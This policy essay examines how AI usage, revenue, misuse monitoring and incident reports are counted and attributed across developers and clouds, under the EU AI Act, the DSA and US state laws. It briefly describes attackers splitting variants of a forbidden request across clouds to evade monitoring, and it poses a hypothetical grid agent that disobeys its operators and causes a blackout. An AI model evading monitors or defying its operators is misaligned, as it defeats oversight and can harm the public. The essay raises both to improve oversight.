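
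A model that reaches 10,000 isn't designated automatically. A recital on the European Commission's AI Act website calls for an overall assessment that also covers the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The presumption therefore matters most for popular models below the compute threshold, such as a small model distilled from a much larger one.

The annex doesn't define a registered business user, so it's unclear whether a bank that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock counts as one. The wording favours counting it, because the test is how many businesses the model has reached, and the annex doesn't require the developer to supply them directly. If cloud customers didn't count, a developer that sold only through clouds would have no registered business users.

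It's harder to say when a cloud's customer becomes a user of a particular model. On the broadest reading, a cloud with 10,000 European business customers makes a model available to all of them as soon as it lists the model in its catalogue. A narrower reading would count only businesses that have accepted the model's terms or switched it on. The narrower reading seems more sensible, because under the broadest one a model nobody has tried could meet the test.

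To use Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, a customer consents to a safety addendum once per project, so one company with 20 projects could appear 20 times in a list of consents. A customer with a negotiated price accepts that offer once per billing account.

Suppose a developer sells a model directly to 8,000 European businesses, and a cloud lists 6,000 that use the same model. If the two customer lists don't overlap, the model has 14,000 business users. If every business on the cloud's list also buys directly, the model has only 8,000. The regulator has to match the names on the lists to tell whether the model has more than 10,000 business users.

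A developer whose model is sold through a cloud may not know the customers' names. Microsoft gives Anthropic the contact details and usage volume of customers who use Claude in Microsoft Foundry. AWS's documentation on data protection and abuse detection describes no similar sharing for Bedrock, though AWS's private contract with Anthropic may provide for it.

A business that uses the model inside an accounting package is a weaker candidate to be counted as a user, because it registered with the package's maker and may not know which model it is using. The Commission could still consider such customers in its overall assessment, and probably should if it wants to know how far a fault in the model would spread.

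### How ChatGPT's users are counted

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a more developed method for counting users. It puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU. A recipient must use the service but doesn't need an account, whereas the AI Act's presumption refers to businesses that have access to a model. Under the DSA's recitals, services should count a person who uses both the website and the app only once where possible. Services don't have to track people more closely to do this, so some duplicates will remain.

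OpenAI publishes a six-month average of the number of recipients of ChatGPT search. Search Engine Land reported an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period. The average reached 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* gives 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026.

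Duplicates make a count too high, so they could change the legal result only when the published figure is above the threshold. They are very unlikely to change it here, because more than 70% of the 159.1 million would have to be duplicates for the true number to be below 45 million. There is no sign that OpenAI's figure is off by nearly that much.

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI has four months from notification, or until about the end of December, to meet the extra rules. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks, paying for an outside audit every year and giving approved researchers access to data. The Commission can withdraw the designation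 if ChatGPT stays below 45 million monthly users for a year.

Users count toward the service they use, regardless of who trained the model behind it. A person who asks an OpenAI model a question through a bank's chatbot on Azure isn't a recipient of ChatGPT search. If another company built a search engine on the same model, the search engine's users would count toward that company's threshold. Someone who used both that search engine and ChatGPT search would appear in both figures. This is correct for deciding each service's duties, but adding the figures to estimate how many people use OpenAI's models would count that person twice.

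Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the 159.1 million search users account for only part of ChatGPT's use. Those users account for an even smaller share of the use of OpenAI's models, because the figure leaves out cloud customers. The new audits and researcher access may reveal a lot about ChatGPT, but they won't cover those customers.

### Who can read the traffic and suspend a customer

Each cloud has its own rules on misuse, which vary by model. The table describes the standard arrangements in the most recent documentation. For OpenAI's models on Azure, that documentation dates from May 2026.

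| Cloud and model | What is stored | Who checks it for misuse | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS |
| Bedrock: Claude models released before Fable 5 | Nothing | AWS, automatically, as it processes requests | AWS |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's models, except open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS, automatically | AWS |
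| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Google |
| Google Cloud: OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google and, apparently, OpenAI | Google |
| Foundry: Claude | Flagged content; all traffic for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic or Microsoft |
| Azure's own service: OpenAI's models | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft | Microsoft |

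On Bedrock, AWS checks for misuse, and the model's developer sees none of the stored traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if AWS finds a likely violation, it may ask the customer for an explanation and cut off access to one model or to all of Bedrock.

This is a recent change for Fable. When the model launched in June 2026, customers had to turn on a setting that let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic for human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now calls that setting "legacy" and says turning it on doesn't share anything. A reader relying on the June reports would wrongly conclude that Anthropic can look for misuse of its most capable models on Bedrock.

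Google's rules give developers a larger role. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs of models that Google classes as advanced. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must also agree to share their data with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from the summer of 2026, says that the stored data stays in Google Cloud. Customers could share data with Anthropic without it leaving Google Cloud if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there, but the two pages don't make clear how much Anthropic's staff can read.

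OpenAI may therefore be able to detect misuse of GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud that it couldn't detect on Bedrock, where AWS stores only the OpenAI traffic that its software flags and doesn't share it with OpenAI. The stricter logging doesn't cover other Claude models on Google Cloud, such as recent versions of Opus and Sonnet, unless a customer uses them in Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work.

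In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude and reviews flagged content itself. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that such content could leave Azure even if the customer had chosen to keep data processing there. According to Anthropic's current documentation, flagged content stays on Azure, while safety scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic can therefore count flagged requests without moving their text out of Azure.

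Microsoft's software checks the use of OpenAI's models on Azure for signs of abuse. It may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by AI and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Some customers can get permission to switch off the human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

Customers of the same model can thus have different companies in charge of spotting misuse, depending on the service they use. A customer who moves from Claude on Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS still gets an AWS bill, but Anthropic handles the stored data instead of AWS.

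Splitting the monitoring between companies makes some misuse harder to find. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If the attacker sends 100 through each of three clouds, each cloud provider sees only a third of the requests. This is a good argument for looking across accounts, though developers also have a commercial interest in receiving more data.

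Anthropic plans to change the arrangement again for large organisations. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's new system, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Software checks the logs and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Until the system is ready, AWS is letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with nothing stored, through December 31, 2026.

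This will help banks and hospitals that can't let outsiders read their data. It could also allow a bank to deal privately with an employee who misuses Claude, so that the case never appears in anyone's published figures. How often this happens will depend on whether customers have to report confirmed cases, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't address.

### What usage and misuse reports can cover

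Studies of how people use AI usually rely on a developer's own logs. OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT covered only consumer accounts. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 covered its own app and API. Both left out people who used the developer's models through other companies' clouds, so neither sampled all of the models' users.

Counts of banned accounts probably have a similar limit. A developer can close an account that it manages, but AWS decides whether to suspend a Bedrock customer. If AWS doesn't tell Anthropic, the suspension can't appear in Anthropic's total. The same attacker could also lose accounts with Anthropic, AWS and Google, and adding the three totals would count one person three times. An attacker banned by one company may still be able to use the others.

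Developers' threat reports describe hacking, fraud and other misuse that the developers have found. The reports are more useful as case studies than as counts, because a developer may have no way to see misuse that happens through a cloud. It can include such a case if the cloud tells it about one, but if a report includes none, that is only weak evidence that they don't occur.

Clouds accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the share of model use that Anthropic can't see may be smaller. The 48% may include sales through Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs Claude itself, and Google shares some traffic with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a breakdown that would show how much use it can't see.

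A cloud's share of a developer's revenue doesn't measure its share of users either. Suppose a developer has a million free users and 10,000 subscribers who together pay $1 million. It earns another $1 million from a bank whose 500 employees use the model through a cloud. The cloud accounts for half of the revenue but only about one user in 2,000.

Misuse isn't necessarily proportional to revenue or the number of users. Businesses that use models through a cloud have contracts and often their own security teams, which may make misuse less common. But Anthropic reports that some attackers have stolen companies' login details, and a single stolen account could do more damage than thousands of free users who break minor rules. A low recorded rate of misuse among a cloud's customers might also mean that little was done to detect it.

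The table shows how much the missing part could change the overall rate of misuse. It gives that rate under different assumptions about the clouds, for a hypothetical developer that finds 10 cases per million requests in its own traffic.

| Share of requests that go through clouds | If clouds have 2 cases per million | If clouds have 30 cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 per million | 14 per million |
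| 50% | 6 per million | 20 per million |

With half of the requests missing, the true rate could be well below the developer's figure or twice as high. More data from the developer's own customers wouldn't narrow that range, but even a small random sample of requests from the clouds would help, if the clouds checked it the same way.

Another error is to divide the developer's misuse cases by all use of its models. If clouds handle half of the requests, this turns 10 cases per million into 5, even though nobody has checked the cloud requests for misuse. The developer should divide by the requests it could examine.

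### Three incident reports or none

The laws that require incident reports mostly put the duty on the developer, whether or not it can see what happened.

| Company | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must report serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | Must report critical safety incidents involving a frontier model |
| Host | No duty for a model it only hosts | No duty |
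| Application maker | Must report serious incidents if its product is a high-risk AI system, once those rules apply | No duty |

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk reports serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps to run a power grid. Once those rules apply, the maker of a high-risk system will report serious incidents to a national authority, and a business that uses the system will have to tell the maker about them.

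The state laws, which apply to frontier developers, cover a narrower set of events. California's law mainly covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a risk more likely. An ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help wouldn't qualify.

Suppose the high-risk rules are in force and a power company uses an AI agent to help run its grid in Germany. A software firm built the agent on a frontier model that it reaches through a cloud. The agent stops obeying its operators and cuts off the electricity, and several people are hurt. The software firm reports to a German authority, and the model's developer reports to the AI Office and California, and possibly to New York and Illinois. A researcher who added up the authorities' figures would count at least three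 incidents instead of one.

The same event could also produce no reports. Before the high-risk rules apply, the software firm has no duty under them. The cloud might notice the strange traffic and suspend the account, but neither set of laws requires it to report the incident. The developer can't read the traffic, so it has nothing to report unless someone tells it that its model was involved. California's 15-day limit starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Every company could follow the law, and the authorities could still learn of the blackout from the news without knowing that an AI model was involved.

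Contracts may close some of this gap. A cloud could promise to tell the developer about serious misuse, and the developer could require application makers to do the same. In June 2026 AWS still said it might share statistics from its abuse-detection software with model developers, though not customers' prompts. Its current page no longer includes this statement. The companies may have a private agreement instead, but a regulator can't assume they do.

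California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an employee of the cloud or the software firm could report one. This is a useful backstop, but it depends on someone recognising the incident and deciding to report it.

These laws and terms show how an authority could count an incident three times or miss it, but not that either has happened. No regulator appears to have published an example. Missed incidents would be hard to find because there is no report to examine.

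Missing an incident is much the worse of the two errors. Several reports of one event can also be more useful than one, because each company knows something different. In the blackout, the developer would know how it had tested the model, the cloud would know what else the account had been doing, and the software firm would know what the agent had permission to control. If the law required only one report, the authority might never learn what the other two companies knew.

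Duplicate reports become a problem when nobody can tell that they describe the same event. AWS may file its own report of an illegal image of child abuse with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that collects such reports. If an application maker reports the same image, a digital fingerprint of the file can show that the two reports match. An AI agent's failure leaves no single file to compare, but the companies' records may still share an identifier. Anthropic tells Foundry customers who need help to quote two request numbers, which support staff can use to find the same request in both Anthropic's and Azure's systems. Incident reports could include these numbers too.

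## Ways to prevent double counting

Most of the overlaps in revenue and token figures would disappear if companies kept one shared record of each sale made through a cloud, though no law appears to require this. The table shows what the record might contain for a bank that spends $100 on Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The $100 is split using the average cloud fee from Anthropic's 2025 figures, and the token count is hypothetical.

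| Developer | Host | Seller | Tokens | Customer price | Developer's share | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic | 20 million | $100 | $84 | $16 |

The shares always add up to the customer price. If the bank bought through a router that added a $5 fee, the price would be $105 and the record would need a column for the router's share. The token count would still be 20 million, because the model processed the request only once.

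| Earlier question | Answer from the record |
|---|---|
| How much revenue does Anthropic book? | $100 as principal, $84 as agent |
| How much does the sale add to customer spending on AI? | $100 |
| How many tokens does it add to an industry total? | 20 million |
| Who gets credit for the tokens? | AWS in a ranking of hosts, Anthropic in a ranking of developers |
| How much counts toward a state's $500 million threshold? | $100 or $84, depending on how the state defines revenue |
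| Which company should a regulator ask about misuse? | AWS first, because it ran the model |

The record would also identify a model's developer when the developer earns nothing from a sale, as is reportedly now the case for OpenAI's models on Azure.

If the buyer were the coding company Cursor instead of a bank, the $100 would appear again in the price of Cursor's product. The record would therefore need to include whether the buyer builds the model into something it sells. It would not cover training compute, free use or a developer's internal use, because none of these involves a sale.

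### Greenhouse gas accounts

Companies can also publish overlapping figures without misleading anyone, as long as readers know which ones to add together. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of rules for measuring corporate emissions, takes this approach by dividing emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company emits directly, Scope 2 comes from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including its suppliers.

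Suppose a power station emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide to supply a cloud that runs a model for a bank.

| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 10 tonnes | – | – |
| Cloud | – | 10 tonnes | – |
| Bank | – | – | 10 tonnes |

The three accounts add up to 30 tonnes, although only 10 entered the atmosphere. The overlap is deliberate, because each company can help reduce the emissions. The power company can change its fuel, the cloud provider can buy cleaner electricity and the bank can use a smaller model. Adding only Scope 1 emissions across companies gives the total without double counting.

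The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* criticizes this design, listing duplicate counting across companies among the problems that Scope 3 inherited from life-cycle analysis, a method for estimating a product's emissions from raw materials to disposal. The criticism is fair if people add up different companies' Scope 3 figures, but it matters less if they use the figures only to judge one company's choices.

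The same approach would work for tokens. Each company would report, as its direct figure, the tokens processed by models it runs, and list other usage separately. A developer could still publish the total use of its models, as long as nobody added the clouds' figures to it.

Better labels would help too. A draft in GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) would make companies split their Scope 3 emissions by type of data. Companies that have had any of these figures checked would have to say whether the figures were fully, partially or not verified. The draft also adds a category for activities that a company only facilitates, which is similar to a router's role. GHG Protocol (2026) expects to publish the final standard in late 2028, 17 years after the current one, so an equivalent for AI could take a long time to agree.

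The Protocol is a voluntary standard, but some laws require similar reporting. According to Llopis-Garcia (2026) in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, the largest EU companies must report each significant Scope 3 category if climate change is material to their business. From 2027, revised EU standards also call for these companies to report emissions from purchased cloud and data-centre services separately, where applicable.

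### What a customer can't see on its bill

Llopis-Garcia, who works at the Barcelona company SOMA AI, first published his paper in June 2026 and later revised it. He wanted to use a company's bills to estimate the emissions from its AI use. Those bills may show tokens, messages, user licences or only the amount spent. Developers of closed models seldom disclose the models' size, and the customer often doesn't know where the model ran or how much energy it used. Sometimes the customer can't identify the model. For example, Microsoft's usage reports for 365 Copilot give prompts and active days but don't name the model.

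In his example of a 200-person firm, he estimates that its use of OpenAI's API and ChatGPT Enterprise caused 8.5 kg of emissions in a year. The figure could be from 1.5 to 8.8 kg, depending on where the models ran. It would have been 2.5 kg if he had put every model one size class lower, and 26.1 kg if he had put them one class higher. The firm also spent €8,000 on Notion, an office application with AI features, but he could not separate the AI from the rest of the subscription.

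These are estimates, and Llopis-Garcia has not tested them against metered energy. He also warns that customers' estimates may not add up to the host's total emissions, because hosts don't publish how they divide their emissions among customers. An industry total built from customers' bills would have the same problem. The total would be much more reliable if hosts supplied the model and location for each sale.

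### Gross and net revenue side by side

Companies in other industries already publish what customers paid alongside their own revenue. Uber, for example, reports both gross bookings and revenue. An AI developer could do the same for each sales channel, showing what customers spent, what its partners kept and what it received.

No rule appears to require AI developers to report both gross and net revenue. US accounting standards make listed companies break down their revenue and suggest sales channels as one way to do it, but they don't require both figures. A developer that published both would need to label them carefully, because SEC staff guidance warns that a company may mislead investors if it presents gross revenue when the accounting rules call for net, or the reverse. The developer could avoid this by calling the larger figure "customer spending".

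Reporting revenue alongside customer spending might have prevented the confusion over OpenAI's $70 billion. If the gross-up explanation is correct, investors would have seen about $50 billion of revenue next to $70 billion of customer spending. A breakdown by channel would also show how much of Anthropic's partner fees went to clouds. But a rule for listed companies wouldn't cover OpenAI while it remains private.

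### Revenue at the customer's price

A state could define a developer's gross revenue to include everything customers paid for access to its models, before any company took its share. The developer's accounting method would then make no difference. No state appears to have proposed this definition.

The definition would have to include only the price of access to the model. Otherwise a developer could get credit for the full price of an accounting package that uses its model for one small feature. If a cloud sold model access and storage for a single price, it could divide that price in proportion to what each would cost separately, as accounting rules generally require for bundles.

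If cloud providers kept 80% of a developer's sales, the developer would reach the threshold with only $100 million of its own revenue. That conflicts with California's aim of protecting smaller companies. The customer's price is the better measure if lawmakers care about how widely people use a model, and the developer's own share is better if they care about whether the developer can afford an audit.

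### One reporter and shared identifiers

A developer that licenses its model to a cloud can't report the customer's price unless the cloud supplies it. Financial regulators have dealt with a similar risk of double counting in derivatives, where both parties have a record of the same contract. US law generally requires one party to report the contract. EU law generally requires both to report it with the same transaction code, so regulators can match the two reports. Each company also has its own identification code.

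Either the cloud provider or the AI developer could report each month's sales, and the other could confirm or dispute the figures. AWS could report sales of Claude on Bedrock because it knows the price, the customer and the token count. For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and Microsoft sends the bill, so whichever company reports the sales would need some figures from the other. The companies already have to agree on most of these numbers to pay each other.

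Confirmation works best when the two companies have opposite interests. If AWS overstated its share of a sale, Anthropic would want to correct the figure. But both may earn more when a customer's token count is too high, so regulators would still need to check a sample of token counts themselves.

For incidents, regulators should let several companies report the same event, but require a common incident number.

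Matching records also requires common names for models, hosts and customers. The FinOps Foundation's draft billing standard would cover the models, but a regulator would also need a customer code that works across sellers. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed compute audits already link cloud records to a customer identifier. If every cloud used the same identifier for each customer, a regulator could recognise a developer that split its training among three clouds. It could also tell whether a developer's 8,000 direct customers and a cloud's 6,000 were the same businesses.

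A regulator could issue the codes and keep the list of names to itself, so clouds wouldn't have to share their customer lists with developers. A company with many subsidiaries would need to link their codes to the parent company, or it could still be counted several times.

### Training, customers and internal use

A sales record can't show how developers divide their compute. Regulators could ask large developers to report chip-hours separately for training and research, paying customers, free users, and internal use of finished models. This would go beyond the three state laws, which don't require developers to report the amount of internal use.

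Developers know which accounts belong to their staff, so they can identify most internal use. Activities that fit two categories are harder to classify. When a model writes training data for another model, for example, its developer is using it internally and also training the other model. Regulators could classify this work by its purpose and count it only as training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends itemised, auditable accounts, which would let a regulator check how the work was classified.

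Training and research should also be reported on separate lines. Llopis-Garcia cites estimates that final training runs make up only about 10–23% of the compute developers use for research and development, so a figure for final runs alone would miss most of that compute.

### Regulating companies by their research spending

Another approach is to decide which companies have duties without measuring their sales. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that apply to large developers as companies. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in a company's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Company-wide rules could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as poor protection of research secrets.

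Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration, and they say lawmakers could count spending on compute alone. The state laws instead use a revenue threshold, which applies only to developers of frontier models.

The result of a spending test wouldn't depend on whether a developer booked cloud sales gross or net, and the test could cover a laboratory with no revenue. Regulators wouldn't have to divide the cost of a teacher model among its students, because all of it would count toward the same company. If the test included planned spending, it would cover a fast-growing developer sooner than a test based on last year's revenue does.

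But the test makes the cost of compute more important, and that cost depends on who owns the chips. Suppose three developers use identical chips for the same number of hours and have no other research costs.

| How the developer gets its compute | Recorded annual cost | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents at the market price | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Rents at a discount from a cloud that has invested in it | $800 million | No |
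| Owns the chips | $900 million | No |

The owner's figure spreads the purchase price over several years. If the law instead counted the full price in the year of purchase, the owner might be covered that year and exempt the next. The sample law doesn't address this. Regulators could value all compute at the market rental price. This would extend Casper and colleagues' suggestion that developers use market values to estimate costs they can't measure directly.

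When researchers and customers share chips, whether a developer is covered can also depend on how the cost is split between them. Suppose a developer spends $1.4 billion on shared chips. If research accounts for 60% of the cost, it spent $840 million on research and is exempt, but at 75% it spent $1.05 billion and is covered. The split wouldn't matter for a developer as large as Anthropic, which is far above the limit.

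Two companies could also spend $600 million each on the same model and both stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to use methods such as banking law's tests for common control to deal with companies that split their spending to avoid the rules. Those tests suit subsidiaries better than independent partners. Casper and colleagues would count formal partners as a single developer, which would close this gap.

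The sample law also covers "any activity intended to develop or train" an advanced model. A cloud that built a data centre for one developer's training might therefore count as a developer itself, and both companies could include the same costs. An explicit exemption for hosts would prevent this.

A spending test still requires deciding who is credited with rented and shared compute, but it probably makes the attribution problem smaller. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, and the accounting matters only for those near the spending limit. They accept that such a test would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier became dangerous. A spending test also wouldn't produce industry totals for tokens or revenue.

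### Cost, secrecy and small firms

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounts burden companies and can put sensitive information at risk, and leave regulators to weigh this against the benefits. Sales records should be a modest burden for a large developer and a major cloud, which already exchange much of the information. A small router or application maker would find it harder to match its records to theirs.

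Lawmakers could limit the reporting duty to models from large developers and make the host report on behalf of smaller companies. EU derivatives law similarly makes a bank report on behalf of a small non-financial firm it trades with. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold saves regulators' time as well as protecting small companies. But the total would then omit small hosts running open-weight models. Regulators could estimate that usage from a sample, as statisticians often do for small businesses.

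Companies have good reason to keep their shares of each sale secret. If Google learned that Amazon kept a larger share of Claude sales, it could demand the same. A regulator could keep the individual records confidential and publish only totals, but if a total covered only two clouds, each could subtract its own fees to find the other's. With three clouds, each would learn only the combined fees of the other two.

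Some companies would still try to avoid the rules. A developer could replace machine-written training data, which takes a lot of compute, with human-written data, which takes almost none but can be expensive. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate limits for cost and compute, with the rules applying if either is reached. This would make the rules harder to avoid, but regulators would have to check two figures instead of one.
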